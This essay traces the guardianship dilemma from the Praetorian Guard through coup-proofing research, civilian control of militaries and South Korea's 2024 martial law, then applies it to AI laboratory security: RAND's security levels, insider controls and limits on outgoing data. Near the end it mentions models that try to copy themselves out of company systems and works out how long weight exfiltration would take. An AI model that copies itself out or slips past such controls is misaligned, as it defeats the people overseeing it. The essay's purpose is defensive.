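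The Guard then auctioned the throne. Sulpicianus, the prefect of the city, bid from inside the camp and Didius Julianus, a rich senator, bid from outside the gate, while soldiers carried the offers back and forth. When the price reached 20,000 sesterces per soldier, Julianus raised it by 5,000 and won. Dio had opposed Julianus in court and was not a neutral source. Herodian, another historian of the period, writes that the guards advertised the empire from the camp wall and let Julianus up by ladder (*Herodian 2.6*, translated 1961). But both historians report that the guards sold the throne and feared Sulpicianus would avenge his son-in-law, Pertinax.

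Three frontier governors, each with three legions, soon made their own bids for power. Septimius Severus reached Italy first. The guards had "learned to live delicately", as Dio put it, and did not want to fight him. Severus promised not to harm them if they handed over Pertinax's killers. They arrested the killers, and the Senate condemned Julianus to death after a reign of 66 days.

According to Cassius Dio, Severus executed the killers. *Herodian 2.13* describes how he tricked the rest of the Guard. He invited them to a parade in ceremonial dress, without their weapons, and surrounded them with his own troops. He dismissed them all and threatened to behead any he later found within a hundred miles of Rome. Meanwhile, selected soldiers occupied their camp so that the guardsmen could not go back for their weapons.

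Severus filled the new Guard with the best soldiers from the frontier legions. Edward Gibbon put it at four times the old size. Severus also stationed a legion at Albano, near Rome, and divided the large provinces so that no governor would command three legions, as he had when he was a governor. Even so, the Guard's commander, Macrinus, had Severus's son Caracalla murdered in 217 and took the throne.

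In 306 the Praetorian Guard made Maxentius emperor, according to a chronicle printed with Ammianus Marcellinus's *Res Gestae* (1935). Zosimus records in *New History* 2.17 that Constantine defeated Maxentius in 312, abolished the Guard and destroyed its fortresses. But Constantine still needed bodyguards, so abolishing this one guard did not solve the general problem.

### A guard that must also survive the enemy

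A force strong enough to protect a state is also strong enough to seize it, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. Between 1945 and 2002, coups accounted for more than two-thirds of irregular leadership changes in dictatorships.

In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue that soldiers who overthrow a government inherit its enemies, so they gain nothing unless they win the coup and then survive the next war. This weakens the argument that a ruler with dangerous enemies should fear his own soldiers more because he has to arm more of them.

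Suppose a general values running the country at 10 and serving the present ruler at 5. A coup would succeed 60 percent of the time, but it would leave the army in some disorder, so he is more likely to win the war if he stays loyal.

| Enemy | Value of a coup | Value of loyalty | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 = 5.4 | 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 | Coup |
| Strong | 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3 | 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 | Loyalty |

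Against a weak enemy, the general wins 90 percent of the time after a coup and 95 percent of the time if he stays loyal. Against a strong enemy, he wins 50 percent of the time after a coup and 70 percent of the time if he stays loyal. He stays loyal when the enemy is strong because he would probably not live to enjoy the power he had seized.

The same result holds in the published model for a slightly different reason. There, a coup leaves the army equally strong against the enemy but reduces the general's payoff by a fixed amount, whether he wins or loses. Suppose this amount is 0.7 and his chance of beating a weak enemy is 90 percent either way. A coup is then worth 5.4 − 0.7 = 4.7 and loyalty 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so he prefers a coup. Against a strong enemy, whom he beats half the time, a coup is worth 3 − 0.7 = 2.3 and loyalty 2.5, so he stays loyal. The stronger enemy makes both options worth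 less, but the deduction for a coup is still 0.7.

A ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can avoid a coup. If the enemy is weak, she gives the general fewer weapons. If a coup would succeed only half the time, it is worth about 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5 to him in the table's version of the model, so he stays loyal. She may have to keep the army weaker than the war requires, but in the model she always accepts that.

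The danger comes back if only the general knows how strong the enemy is. If the ruler thinks the enemy is probably strong, she arms him well, and he overthrows her if the enemy is actually weak. If she thinks the enemy is probably weak, she arms him lightly and he stays loyal, but a strong enemy may defeat them both.

The ruler can't simply ask her general how strong the enemy is. He will lose part of his budget if he admits that the enemy is weak, so he has a reason to exaggerate the threat. The model's online *Appendix C* points out that the ruler knows this and may ignore him even when he is telling the truth. It also notes the implication that a ruler afraid of her own army may be safer if she never quite defeats her enemies.

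Coups do seem to be rarer during wars, as the model predicts. But a general at the front also has less opportunity to plot, and the public may rally to the ruler, so this isn't strong evidence for the model in particular.

### Standing aside

Jack Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds that soldiers can betray a ruler without staging a coup, by declining to defend him against a rebellion or a popular uprising. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact because the new rulers need one too.

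If the rebels would keep the general on, in a post worth 4 to him, standing aside gives him 4 for certain. Loyalty gives him only 3.5, so a strong enemy no longer keeps him loyal. Paine concludes that a competent army will defend its ruler only against radicals who threaten everyone in the elite, including the officers.

In 193 the praetorians gave up the emperor Julianus to save themselves. Severus had told them they would go on serving as the emperor's bodyguard, and they believed him, but he broke his promise.

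### Joining the side that will win

A general attempting a coup needs other commanders to join him or at least stay in barracks, and each of them has to guess what the others will do.

Suppose there are ten regiments, and each commander cares most about not ending up on the losing side. If they all expect each other to join a coup, all ten join and it succeeds, but if they all expect each other to stay loyal, they do and it fails. The same opinions of the government can lead to either outcome, so a plotter mainly needs to change what the commanders expect of each other.

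Naunihal Singh made this argument in *Seizing Power* (2014), using data on coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and interviews with officers in Ghana. According to Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), most of the officers told Singh that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They wanted to protect themselves and their soldiers by backing the winner. The same motive could explain why General Thiry gave vague answers to both sides at Reggan in 1961.

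The theory explains why plotters rush to seize radio stations, and why Singh advises them to announce that they have already won rather than argue for their cause. It also explains why senior officers succeed more often than junior ones, since others expect a general to be obeyed. In 1991 the men who tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in Moscow had far more troops than Boris Yeltsin, but Yeltsin's side convinced people that large numbers of soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters began to doubt that their own troops would obey, so they cancelled their attack on the parliament building, and the coup failed.

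The historian Orbach objects that Singh gives too little weight to ideology and civilians. In Japan in February 1936, junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers were starting to think they would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt, and no one with influence could keep supporting it. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters captured a television station and broadcast their message, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Another limitation is that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana.

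These are good objections to the claim that beliefs and crowds don't matter, but they don't refute most of the theory. Japanese officers abandoned the revolt partly because they knew that other officers would obey the emperor. An officer's expectations of his colleagues depend on what he thinks they believe. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* raises a harder case for the theory, a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana. The plotters controlled the information and had confused the senior officers, yet loyal mid-ranking officers simply arrested them.

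### Making a coup harder

Rulers protect themselves in several ways, which specialists call coup-proofing:

| Measure | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rival forces | A presidential guard, militarised police or militia answers to the ruler separately from the army | The army may resent it, and two armed forces can fight a civil war |
| Rotation | Officers move before they can build a personal following | Commanders know their troops and terrain less well |
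| Loyal appointments | Command goes to relatives, or to members of a group that would lose its privileges under another ruler | The ruler has fewer people to choose from, and everyone else has a grievance |
| Split commands | No officer controls enough troops to act alone, and units communicate only through headquarters | Units cooperate badly in a war |

Severus used at least three of these. Saddam Hussein filled sensitive posts in Iraq with Sunni Arabs from around his home town, Tikrit. Syria's government gave its new T-72 tanks first to the units closest to the Assad family.

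Researchers have studied the use of rival forces, or "counterbalancing", most carefully. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, found that coups against rulers who had such forces were less likely to succeed, but no less likely to be attempted. Creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. De Bruin (2021), in *6+1 Questions*, explains that her data cover 110 countries over fifty years and record who supervised each force, how it was armed and where it was based.

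A rival force might defeat a coup because plotters struggle to make secret contact with officers they rarely meet, or because its members resist, expecting a new ruler to disband the force. De Bruin looked closely at sixteen coup attempts, of which twelve failed, and found that resistance mattered much more than the difficulty of secret contact. The best force for guarding against a coup is therefore one that would be disbanded if the coup succeeded.

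A rival force may be worth having even if it provokes more coup attempts. Suppose a ruler faces a 4 percent chance of an attempt each year. About half of all attempts succeed, so he has a 2 percent chance of losing power. If a rival force raises the chance of an attempt to 6 percent but cuts the success rate to a quarter, his risk falls to 1.5 percent. (The figures are invented, apart from the success rate of about half.) He is safer, but his country has 50 percent more coup attempts, and some may turn into civil wars. De Bruin found that an armed rival force makes that escalation more likely. She compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one that became a civil war in 1965.

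The increase in attempts is the less certain finding, because a ruler who expects a coup has more reason to create a new guard. De Bruin acknowledges that she can't rule out this explanation, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*. The type of force also seems to matter, since new militias and intelligence services raised the risk of an attempt, but new presidential guards and militarised police had no clear effect.

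Researchers disagree about whether rival forces deter coup attempts. McMahon and Slantchev cite a 2012 study by Jonathan Powell which found that measures such as parallel forces did reduce attempts. De Bruin's records are better suited to the question because they separate forces that could stop a coup from those that exist only on paper. A coup researcher who reviewed her book for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, wrote that his own work had also left him unimpressed with rival forces as a way to prevent coups. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a study of the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, found that elaborate precautions kept rulers in office longer, but the underlying risk of a coup stayed high.

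### Loyal officers and good ones

When Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, many of Saddam Hussein's loyal commanders turned out to be incompetent. Their slow advance gave the Iranian army, still in disarray after the 1979 revolution, time to recover and push the Iraqis back. Cases like this have persuaded many scholars that rulers trade competence for loyalty, and some think rulers deliberately choose officers who are too incompetent to organise a coup.

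McMahon and Slantchev disagree. In their model, a ruler does better to appoint the ablest general from a privileged group and limit his weapons, since an incompetent general wastes whatever the ruler gives him. They argue that Saddam wanted able officers all along but wrongly assumed that good Baath party members would be good soldiers. He replaced those who failed during the war with Iran. Of the 27 men in his high command in 1987 and 1988, 19 still had the same job or a better one about two years after the war, which suggests that he hadn't tolerated able generals only because he needed them against Iran. Of the other eight, two had died, two had retired, and the fate of four is unknown.

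This is decent evidence that Saddam did not prefer incompetent officers, but these men had already passed his tests of loyalty. It doesn't show how many better officers he had passed over because of their hometown. He also found out who was competent only after a failed invasion, and a country at peace may not find out until it is too late. McMahon and Slantchev concede that if commands are split so that commanders can't easily coordinate a coup, they may not be able to coordinate a battle either.

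### Wagner's march on Moscow

In June 2023 the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, turned on the generals it was fighting alongside in Ukraine. Its owner, Yevgeny Prigozhin, was a former caterer who owed his fortune to President Putin. Wagner had also fought in Syria and Africa, and it operated outside the army's chain of command. Prigozhin had spent months publicly accusing the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, of incompetence, and Putin let the quarrel go on. According to Pursuit's *Why Prigozhin’s march on Moscow was not a coup*, such feuds help Putin because they make a strong challenger less likely and leave him to decide who wins.

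Then Putin backed an order that would have put Wagner's fighters under contract to the defence ministry by 1 July. Crisis Group's *Assessing the Wagner Group's Aborted Run on Moscow* (2023) describes what followed. On the evening of 23 June Prigozhin announced his revolt on Telegram. By morning his men had occupied a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, a city of a million people, and a column was driving north. They shot down six helicopters and a plane, killing at least thirteen people, but met almost no resistance on the ground. They stopped less than 200 kilometres from Moscow, after a deal that gave them an amnesty and sent Prigozhin to Belarus. The revolt was over in less than a day. Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months later.

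Observers disagree about whether this was a coup attempt. CEPA, a think tank, called it a mutiny meant to renegotiate a contract. *When Failed Coups Strengthen Leaders*, published in War on the Rocks, argues that it could be analysed as a coup attempt because Wagner had promised that Russia would "have a new president soon". Either way, an armed force disobeyed the ruler, and every other force had to choose a side.

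An outside enemy restrains a guard only if the guard expects to keep its position. By McMahon and Slantchev's reasoning, Russia's major war should have kept Wagner loyal, but the order of June 2023 was going to end Wagner's independence, which made loyalty worth much less to Prigozhin. If the value of loyalty falls from 5 to 2 in the example with a strong enemy, staying loyal is worth only 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, which is less than a coup worth 3.

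The regular army's behaviour fits Paine's argument better. Many units stood aside, perhaps because their officers expected to keep their posts whoever won. Crisis Group suggests two other explanations: some soldiers may have sympathised with Prigozhin, and some may have been unsure whether he was still acting on the Kremlin's orders, even after Putin denounced the revolt on television. Their doubt was understandable, because Putin had let Prigozhin insult the generals for so long.

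Prigozhin failed to persuade others that he would win. Wagner was too small to beat the Russian army alone, so he needed regular units to join him, but no senior official publicly changed sides. Singh would expect this of a revolt that nobody thinks will succeed. However, Prigozhin called off the march before anyone fought for Moscow, and outsiders don't know what threats or promises Putin made. We therefore can't tell from this case whether rival forces would have resisted, as De Bruin's findings suggest they would.

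### When rival forces help

Wagner, which rebelled, was one of several armed bodies that answered to Putin separately. A ruler who creates a second force to watch the first risks a revolt by either, and trying to take power back from one of them can provoke the revolt he wanted to prevent. Severus took power back from the Praetorian Guard only because he had a larger army outside Rome and caught the guards unarmed.

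A rival force helps most if its members would lose badly from a coup, are close enough to stop one, and can tell at once which orders are genuine. The ruler also needs his own information about outside threats, or he cannot judge how strong each force should be. None of this restrains the ruler, who may use the extra troops against his own people. Many democracies do without such a force, largely because their officers believe a professional soldier should not stage a coup.

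## Theories of civilian control over the military

Political scientists have disagreed since the 1950s about why officers in most democracies regard a coup as unthinkable, and about how far a government can rely on that attitude. Even officers who would never attempt a coup can undermine civilian control by delaying an order, leaking a plan they dislike or exaggerating what a mission would cost.

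### Huntington's bargain

Samuel Huntington set out the best-known theory of civilian control in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Under what he called "objective control", civilians decide whether to fight and for what purpose. They let officers run their own profession and conduct operations, and in return the officers stay out of politics.

Huntington's approach is attractive because a government doesn't have to weaken its army to be safe from it, as rulers do when they split commands or promote their relatives. It also survives elections, because the officers will serve "any civilian group which secures legitimate authority" (quoted in Owens 2003, *Civilian Rumsfeld*), whereas an army loyal to one party threatens the next government.

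*Agency Theory*, an essay on whether such ideas suit African armies, objects that Huntington's argument is circular, because he explains obedience by professionalism but defines professionalism partly as willingness to obey. Samuel Finer had noted in *The Man on Horseback* (1962) that the highly professional officers of Germany and Japan often meddled in politics. Huntington's defenders could reply that those officers weren't truly professional, but then no coup could count as evidence against his theory.

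*Agency Theory* suggests reading Huntington as describing a trade, in which officers obey civilians in exchange for autonomy in military matters. This version can be tested, and it fits the Cold War evidence rather poorly. American civilians intruded on military matters throughout the period, and the officers obeyed anyway. Huntington also thought the United States would have to adopt conservative, more military values to survive the Soviet threat. Instead, the country went through the civil rights movement and expanded its welfare state, yet it outlasted the Soviet Union.

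Civilian interference does not always lose wars. Eliot Cohen's *Supreme Command* (2002) describes how Lincoln and Churchill persistently pressed their generals about operations and won. Blankshain (2020), in *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners*, notes that Cohen hand-picked his cases, so they can't show that interference usually helps.

Risa Brooks argued in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020) that Huntington's ideal can also give officers a justification for disengaging from political questions. An officer who thinks politics is outside his job may plan a campaign without asking what the government wants from it, and treat a minister's questions as interference. He may also be so sure he is apolitical that he doesn't notice his own partisanship.

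The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 looks like an example, because brilliant operations were immediately followed by a badly planned occupation. An essay from the Hoover Institution argued that the Constitution obliges officers to follow the president's orders, but not to keep quiet about a poor plan. But an earlier study by Brooks, which Blankshain summarises, put much of the blame on the civilian side. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld was at odds with his generals and supervised them so tightly that he cut off the discussion he needed.

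### Janowitz and the citizen soldier

The sociologist Morris Janowitz argued in *The Professional Soldier* (1960) that the line between war and peace was fading and that armies were coming to resemble police forces. He concluded that officers could not stand apart from society. They had to understand politics and share many of the values of the civilians they served.

A soldier who sees the people in the street as his own kind will hesitate to shoot them, whoever gives the order, and nobody has to supervise him. The revolt in Algiers that reached General Thiry's test site in 1961 is a good example. Professional paratroopers led it. Conscripts heard President de Gaulle's appeal on their transistor radios, and many refused to follow the rebel officers. (They also wanted to go home, so shared values may not deserve all the credit.)

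The drawback is that soldiers with close ties to society bring its political disputes into the military, so shared values help most when the country largely agrees. Ro (2025), in *The 'Second Image' and Contemporary Civil-Military Relations*, describes how Israeli reservists, many from the air force and cyber units, refused to train or report for duty in 2023 to protest the government's plan to weaken the courts. Opponents of the plan could admire this, but reservists who supported it could use the same method against a policy those opponents favor.

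### Working and shirking

Peter Feaver, who had studied weapon locks with Peter Stein, proposed a theory that depends less on what officers believe. *Armed servants* (Feaver, 2003) applies economists' model of employers and employees to civilians and soldiers. Soldiers "work" when they do what civilians want, in the way civilians want it, and "shirk" when they pursue their own aims, however energetically. Shirking therefore includes leaks, deliberate delays and slanted advice as well as disobedience.

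Civilians first choose how closely to monitor. Soldiers then compare what they would gain by shirking with the punishment they expect. Suppose an officer would gain 10 by shirking and lose 60 if punished. Civilians detect shirking half the time and punish 40 percent of the cases they detect. His expected loss from shirking is 0.5 × 0.4 × 60 = 12, so he works. If the chance of detection halves, the expected loss falls to 6 and he shirks.

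With these invented figures, civilians need to catch a shirking officer about 42 percent of the time. They could instead leave detection at 25 percent and punish twice as often, which brings the expected penalty back to 12, or promote officers who want the same policies as they do and so gain less by shirking. Monitoring also has drawbacks, such as slower decisions and resentment. If an officer's shirking would do civilians 8 units of harm and closer supervision would do 9, they do better to tolerate the shirking.

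Feaver lists several ways to monitor:

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Delegating less | Civilians write the rules on when troops may fire |
| Incentives | A service that performs well gets less supervision |
| Selection | Civilians choose which officers to promote |
| "Fire alarms" | Journalists, think tanks or a rival service raise a complaint |
| "Police patrols" | Auditors and legislators investigate on a regular schedule |
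| Taking authority back | The government gives the task to another agency |

Punishments range from a private rebuke or a smaller budget to forced retirement and prison. Economists usually assume that an employer can punish employees, but civilians can't assume they can punish an army, and attempts to do so have set off coups. Feaver therefore limited his theory to countries where soldiers already accept that civilians may punish them.

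He therefore explains day-to-day obedience but not why the army lets itself be punished. For that he still needs something like Huntington's ethic or Janowitz's shared values. *Agency Theory* replies that outsiders can punish the army, as when southern African states sent troops to Lesotho in 1998 after a suspected coup. It concedes that the African Union's action against Mauritania did not reverse the 2005 coup there.

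### When the soldier knows more

*Agency Theory* compares generals to car mechanics, who earn more if a repair is necessary and advise owners who mostly can't tell whether it is. Generals may exaggerate the dangers of a mission they want to avoid. If they say it needs 200,000 troops, a minister can easily check whether 200,000 went, but finding out that 50,000 would have been enough takes someone who understands war and doesn't work for the generals. If civilians detect slanted advice only one time in ten, the officer's expected loss in the example is 0.1 × 0.4 × 60 = 2.4.

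Better surveillance of the battlefield doesn't solve the problem of civilian control. In *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, Coletta and Feaver (2006) expected commanders who lose autonomy in the field to bargain harder before an operation over how much the president will commit.

Feaver argues that "civilians have the right to be wrong", even when generals know more. An officer can estimate how many soldiers a war would kill, but the estimate doesn't settle whether the aim is worth their deaths. In a democracy, voters and the people they elect should make that judgement. He thought "foolish working" served the republic better than "enlightened shirking", so he wanted officers to argue strenuously against a foolish order and then carry it out.

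President Bush's 2007 decision to send more troops to Iraq, against the advice of his main commanders there, tests this. Feaver (2011), in *The Right to Be Right*, concluded that the decision vindicated neither those who would defer to the generals nor those who would simply overrule them. Deference would have meant no extra troops, while ignoring the generals might have provoked a public revolt that destroyed political support for the plan. Feaver worked on Bush's national security staff during the decision, so he knew it well but was not a neutral judge. Payne (2023) used the same war to study how leaders bargain to avoid the political penalty for being seen to overrule the military.

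### Truman, Clinton and the generals

Feaver's main evidence comes from the United States. In 1951 the unpopular President Truman fired Douglas MacArthur, a war hero who had publicly challenged his policy in Korea. According to Owens's account of Feaver's book, a generation of officers learned from the dismissal to expect punishment for defiance, and they mostly obeyed for the rest of the Cold War even when they disagreed.

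In the 1990s civilians monitored the military closely, yet officers shirked more. Colin Powell, the popular chairman of the Joint Chiefs, helped defeat President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. Clinton had a poor reputation with the military and was in no position to punish him. In the worked example, if the chance of punishment falls from 40 to 20 percent, the expected penalty drops to 6, even though civilians still detect half the shirking.

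This account's weakness is that nobody can observe what officers expect. A historian who infers from officers' obedience that they feared punishment, and then explains the obedience by that fear, is arguing in a circle, much as Huntington did. MacArthur's dismissal helps avoid this problem because it happened before the behaviour it is supposed to explain. But the theory must also explain when civilians will punish, since Truman fired MacArthur and Clinton gave way to another general. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) compares these two cases to look for an explanation.

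In *Four Guardians* (2018), Jeff Donnithorne criticized Feaver for not separating advice given before a decision from obedience after it, and for treating four armed services with different cultures as one agent. He also objected that Feaver looks only at whether officers comply, when they also choose how to comply, and he doubted that an officer who fails at an impossible task has shirked. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Four Guardians*, Army strategist Jim Golby called this critique sharp but too generous to officers, who do sometimes try to avoid missions they dislike.

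### A president who misuses the army

A perfectly obedient army will surround parliament if the president orders it to. Huntington briefly discussed illegal orders and thought an officer should defer to the courts or, if there was no time, study the law and decide for himself. Feaver's model secures obedience to civilians, whatever they want. Ro thinks the old question of who guards the guardians must now also cover the civilians who command them.

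On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television. He later said he had meant to warn the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly. He had called 11 cabinet members to his office beforehand, but several testified that he told them his decision without asking for their views (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). Generals sent troops to the Assembly and the election commission and formed teams to arrest politicians.

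South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly's 300 members demand it. In December 2024, lawmakers got past soldiers and police, and 190 of them voted to end martial law. In *2 years later, Assembly security officer recounts holding off martial law troops* (Park, 2026), one of the building's security officers says he held on to two soldiers as they pushed past his colleagues. If the troops had removed 40 of those lawmakers before the vote, only 150 would have remained, one short of a majority.

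The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. It found that the Assembly could vote quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, for instance, testified that his commander had told him to bring the lawmakers out, and that he had stopped the units following him before they crossed the river to the Assembly.

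In Feaver's terms, Cho shirked, and enlightened shirking helped save South Korea's democracy. A defender of the theory can answer that the public, not Yoon, was the final principal. Blankshain describes a chain in which the public delegates power to a government, which delegates the use of force to the army. On that view, Cho was working for the public, which Yoon had betrayed. This seems right, but it leaves a colonel to decide in the middle of the night which civilians he works for. Janowitz's theory may better explain why so many soldiers hesitated in front of a crowd, though some were probably just confused or waiting to see who would win.

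### What the Korean courts did next

A court sentenced Yoon to life in prison in February 2026 for leading an insurrection. Prosecutors want the death penalty, and the appeal court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026). In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year term, partly for denying cabinet members their right to deliberate.

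In September a Seoul court also sent five former commanders who had obeyed him to prison for between nine and 18 years (The Korea Times, *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles*, 2026). The judges said the commanders had "abandoned the military's political neutrality". A month later another court acquitted two former generals accused of helping to plan martial law at a burger restaurant (The Korea Herald, *Court acquits ex-generals accused of planning martial law at burger joint*, 2026).

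These prison sentences change the calculation for the next officer. Suppose the penalty for obeying a president whose attempt fails is as bad as the penalty for refusing one whose attempt succeeds. An officer who wants to minimize his expected punishment would then obey if he thinks the attempt is more likely to succeed than fail. If the penalty for obeying is twice as bad, he would obey only if he thinks the chance of success is above two in three. Long sentences may also backfire, because an officer who has already sent his troops has more reason to make sure the attempt succeeds.

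### Unlawful orders in the United States

American soldiers must obey lawful orders, and military law presumes that an order is lawful. A soldier who refuses an order as unlawful risks a court later ruling that it was lawful. The presumption doesn't cover an order that is plainly criminal, and "I was following orders" is no defence if a person of ordinary sense would have known the order was illegal. When it is less clear whether an order is lawful, a soldier depends on legal advice.

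In February 2025 President Trump fired General Charles Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, well before his four-year term ended. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the head of the Navy and moved to replace the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Five former defense secretaries, who had served presidents of both parties, protested to Congress.

The president has the authority to make these dismissals, and Feaver's model needs civilians who are willing to fire generals. But the administration did not accuse Brown of disobedience, whereas Truman dismissed MacArthur for open defiance. If officers can't tell what would get them fired, they may hold back unwelcome advice as well as avoid shirking. Replacing the lawyers is more worrying, because officers would ask them whether a doubtful order is legal.

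In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or the intelligence agencies published a video reminding troops that they could refuse illegal orders. Trump called it seditious. Hegseth objected that the six hadn't named any illegal order, and a vague warning might lead soldiers to doubt lawful ones. In January 2026 he censured one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and began proceedings to reduce his retirement rank. A federal judge blocked the punishment the next month while Kelly's lawsuit continued. Although the video only restated the law, a lieutenant who saw how Kelly was treated would reasonably conclude that refusing an order is dangerous.

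### Giving soldiers a way to object

South Korean law requires soldiers to obey their superiors' orders in the course of duty. In June 2026 the defence ministry was preparing an amendment under which soldiers would first object to an order, so that its legality could be reviewed, and could refuse it in certain cases (김, *軍명령 거부절차 마련 검토…우선 이의제기→위법시 거부 가능*, 2026). Soldiers would then not have to choose immediately between obedience and mutiny. The procedure would do little to help if the person hearing the objection were part of a plot, as the defence minister was in 2024.

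Some illegal orders also look ordinary to the people who carry them out. On 4 December 2026, an appeal court reduced former South Korean president Yoon's sentence from 30 years to 23 over drones sent to Pyongyang in October 2024 (Xinhua, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*, 2026). Prosecutors said he had wanted to provoke the North and create a pretext for martial law, which a drone crew could hardly have worked out from a flight plan.

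A clear rule is easier to apply. In 2025 South Korea's National Assembly amended the martial law act to bar soldiers and police from entering its building without the speaker's permission. A soldier doesn't need legal advice to know whether he is in the building. President Lee Jae Myung has since promised further safeguards, including a constitutional amendment, according to The Korea Times' *Lee vows sweeping social reforms, eradication of injustices on martial law anniv* (2026).

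Civilians can keep soldiers obedient through monitoring and punishment if they understand the soldiers' work well enough to judge it and the soldiers accept their right to do so. Restraining the civilian leader requires a second authority that soldiers recognise and that can act within hours. In Seoul, the troops left soon after the Assembly voted, but it could vote only because enough lawmakers had reached the chamber.

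## What AI laboratories have borrowed so far

South Korean soldiers could learn from their constitution which vote could overrule their president, but employees of an AI laboratory mostly have to rely on the company's own rules, which its executives write and can change.

Some of those rules are public because California and New York now require developers of frontier models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risks from models they use only internally. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, point out that neither state sets a minimum standard. A company has to describe what it does and then keep to it. The European Union's code of practice goes further and requires the companies that sign it to protect against insiders, including models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. The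 published plans are much better evidence of what a company has been willing to promise than of what its staff do.

### RAND's security levels

Much of the borrowing goes back to a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), whose staff interviewed 32 experts about how to stop people from stealing model weights. The report sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers it should probably stop. The two lowest levels cover basic good practice but not insiders.

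| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Disgruntled employees, industrial spies, criminal gangs | Few people with access, approval by several people, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, occasional tests of employees' integrity, vetting of investors |
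| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except when in production use, supervised access for everyone |

RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, the highest of its five security levels. The experts it consulted disagreed more about the higher levels, especially about how many people should have access to the model weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable.

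RAND's security levels cover theft but not tampering or the misuse of authorised access, so a laboratory could reach SL5 while its chief executive uses the model for his own purposes.

Later work has extended the levels. RAND has written a similar scale for algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model, which are harder to lock up because staff carry them in their heads. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of detailed rules for the top level, produced with help from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. The rules would cut the network off from the outside world and let people into the most sensitive areas without an escort only if they held the highest of five clearances. Even they would have to go in pairs, as in the Air Force's no-lone zones. But the company's own security chief or site manager would certify the building.

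The draft is meant to let companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, today's best practice falls short of SL5. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, estimate that laboratories could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two or three, but that SL5 would take at least five years and require government help. This implies that some laboratories had not reached SL3, the lowest level that covers insiders. Three of the paper's twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to laboratories, so they have a commercial interest in higher standards.

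### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they do

In 2025 Anthropic described its "ASL-3" standard, a set of safeguards for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The security measures include authorisation by two people, limits on how fast data can leave the network, and control over what software runs on employees' devices. Anthropic meant them to protect against non-state attackers. In February 2026 it published a third version of its safety policy, which it calls voluntary (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the think tank GovAI, reports that the company committed to keep at least the ASL-3 protections for models that might help make such weapons, whatever its competitors do.

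In its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI says that it encrypts model weights, requires several people to approve access to them, and keeps detailed logs. It also says that it screens employees and contractors, watches for unusual activity, and runs models in sandboxes (closed-off environments that restrict outgoing connections by default).

OpenAI has no separate rules for executives there, so the last column of this table is partly inference.

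| Measure | What it resembles | Whom it binds | Executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by several people | The two-person rule | Anyone who wants access to the weights | No stated exemption, but they may be able to choose the approvers |
| Limits on outgoing data | The limit on attempts at a coded lock | Everyone on the network | Bound unless they can have the limit changed |
| Hardware protection of weights | The permissive action link (PAL) | Even the people who run the computers, once it exists | Depends on who holds the keys |
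| Separate safety review | A bank's independent risk staff | Product teams | Can overrule it at OpenAI |
| Logging and monitoring | A bank's daily reconciliation | Staff, contractors and AI agents | OpenAI does not say who would read the logs of their use |
| Staff vetting | The personnel reliability program | Employees and contractors | OpenAI does not say who would vet them |

The limit on outgoing data relies on the weights being large. Suppose a model fills two terabytes and the connection out of the building carries at most one megabyte a second. A thief would need about 23 days to send out a full copy, which gives somebody time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful, while others thought it both ineffective and very disruptive to legitimate work.

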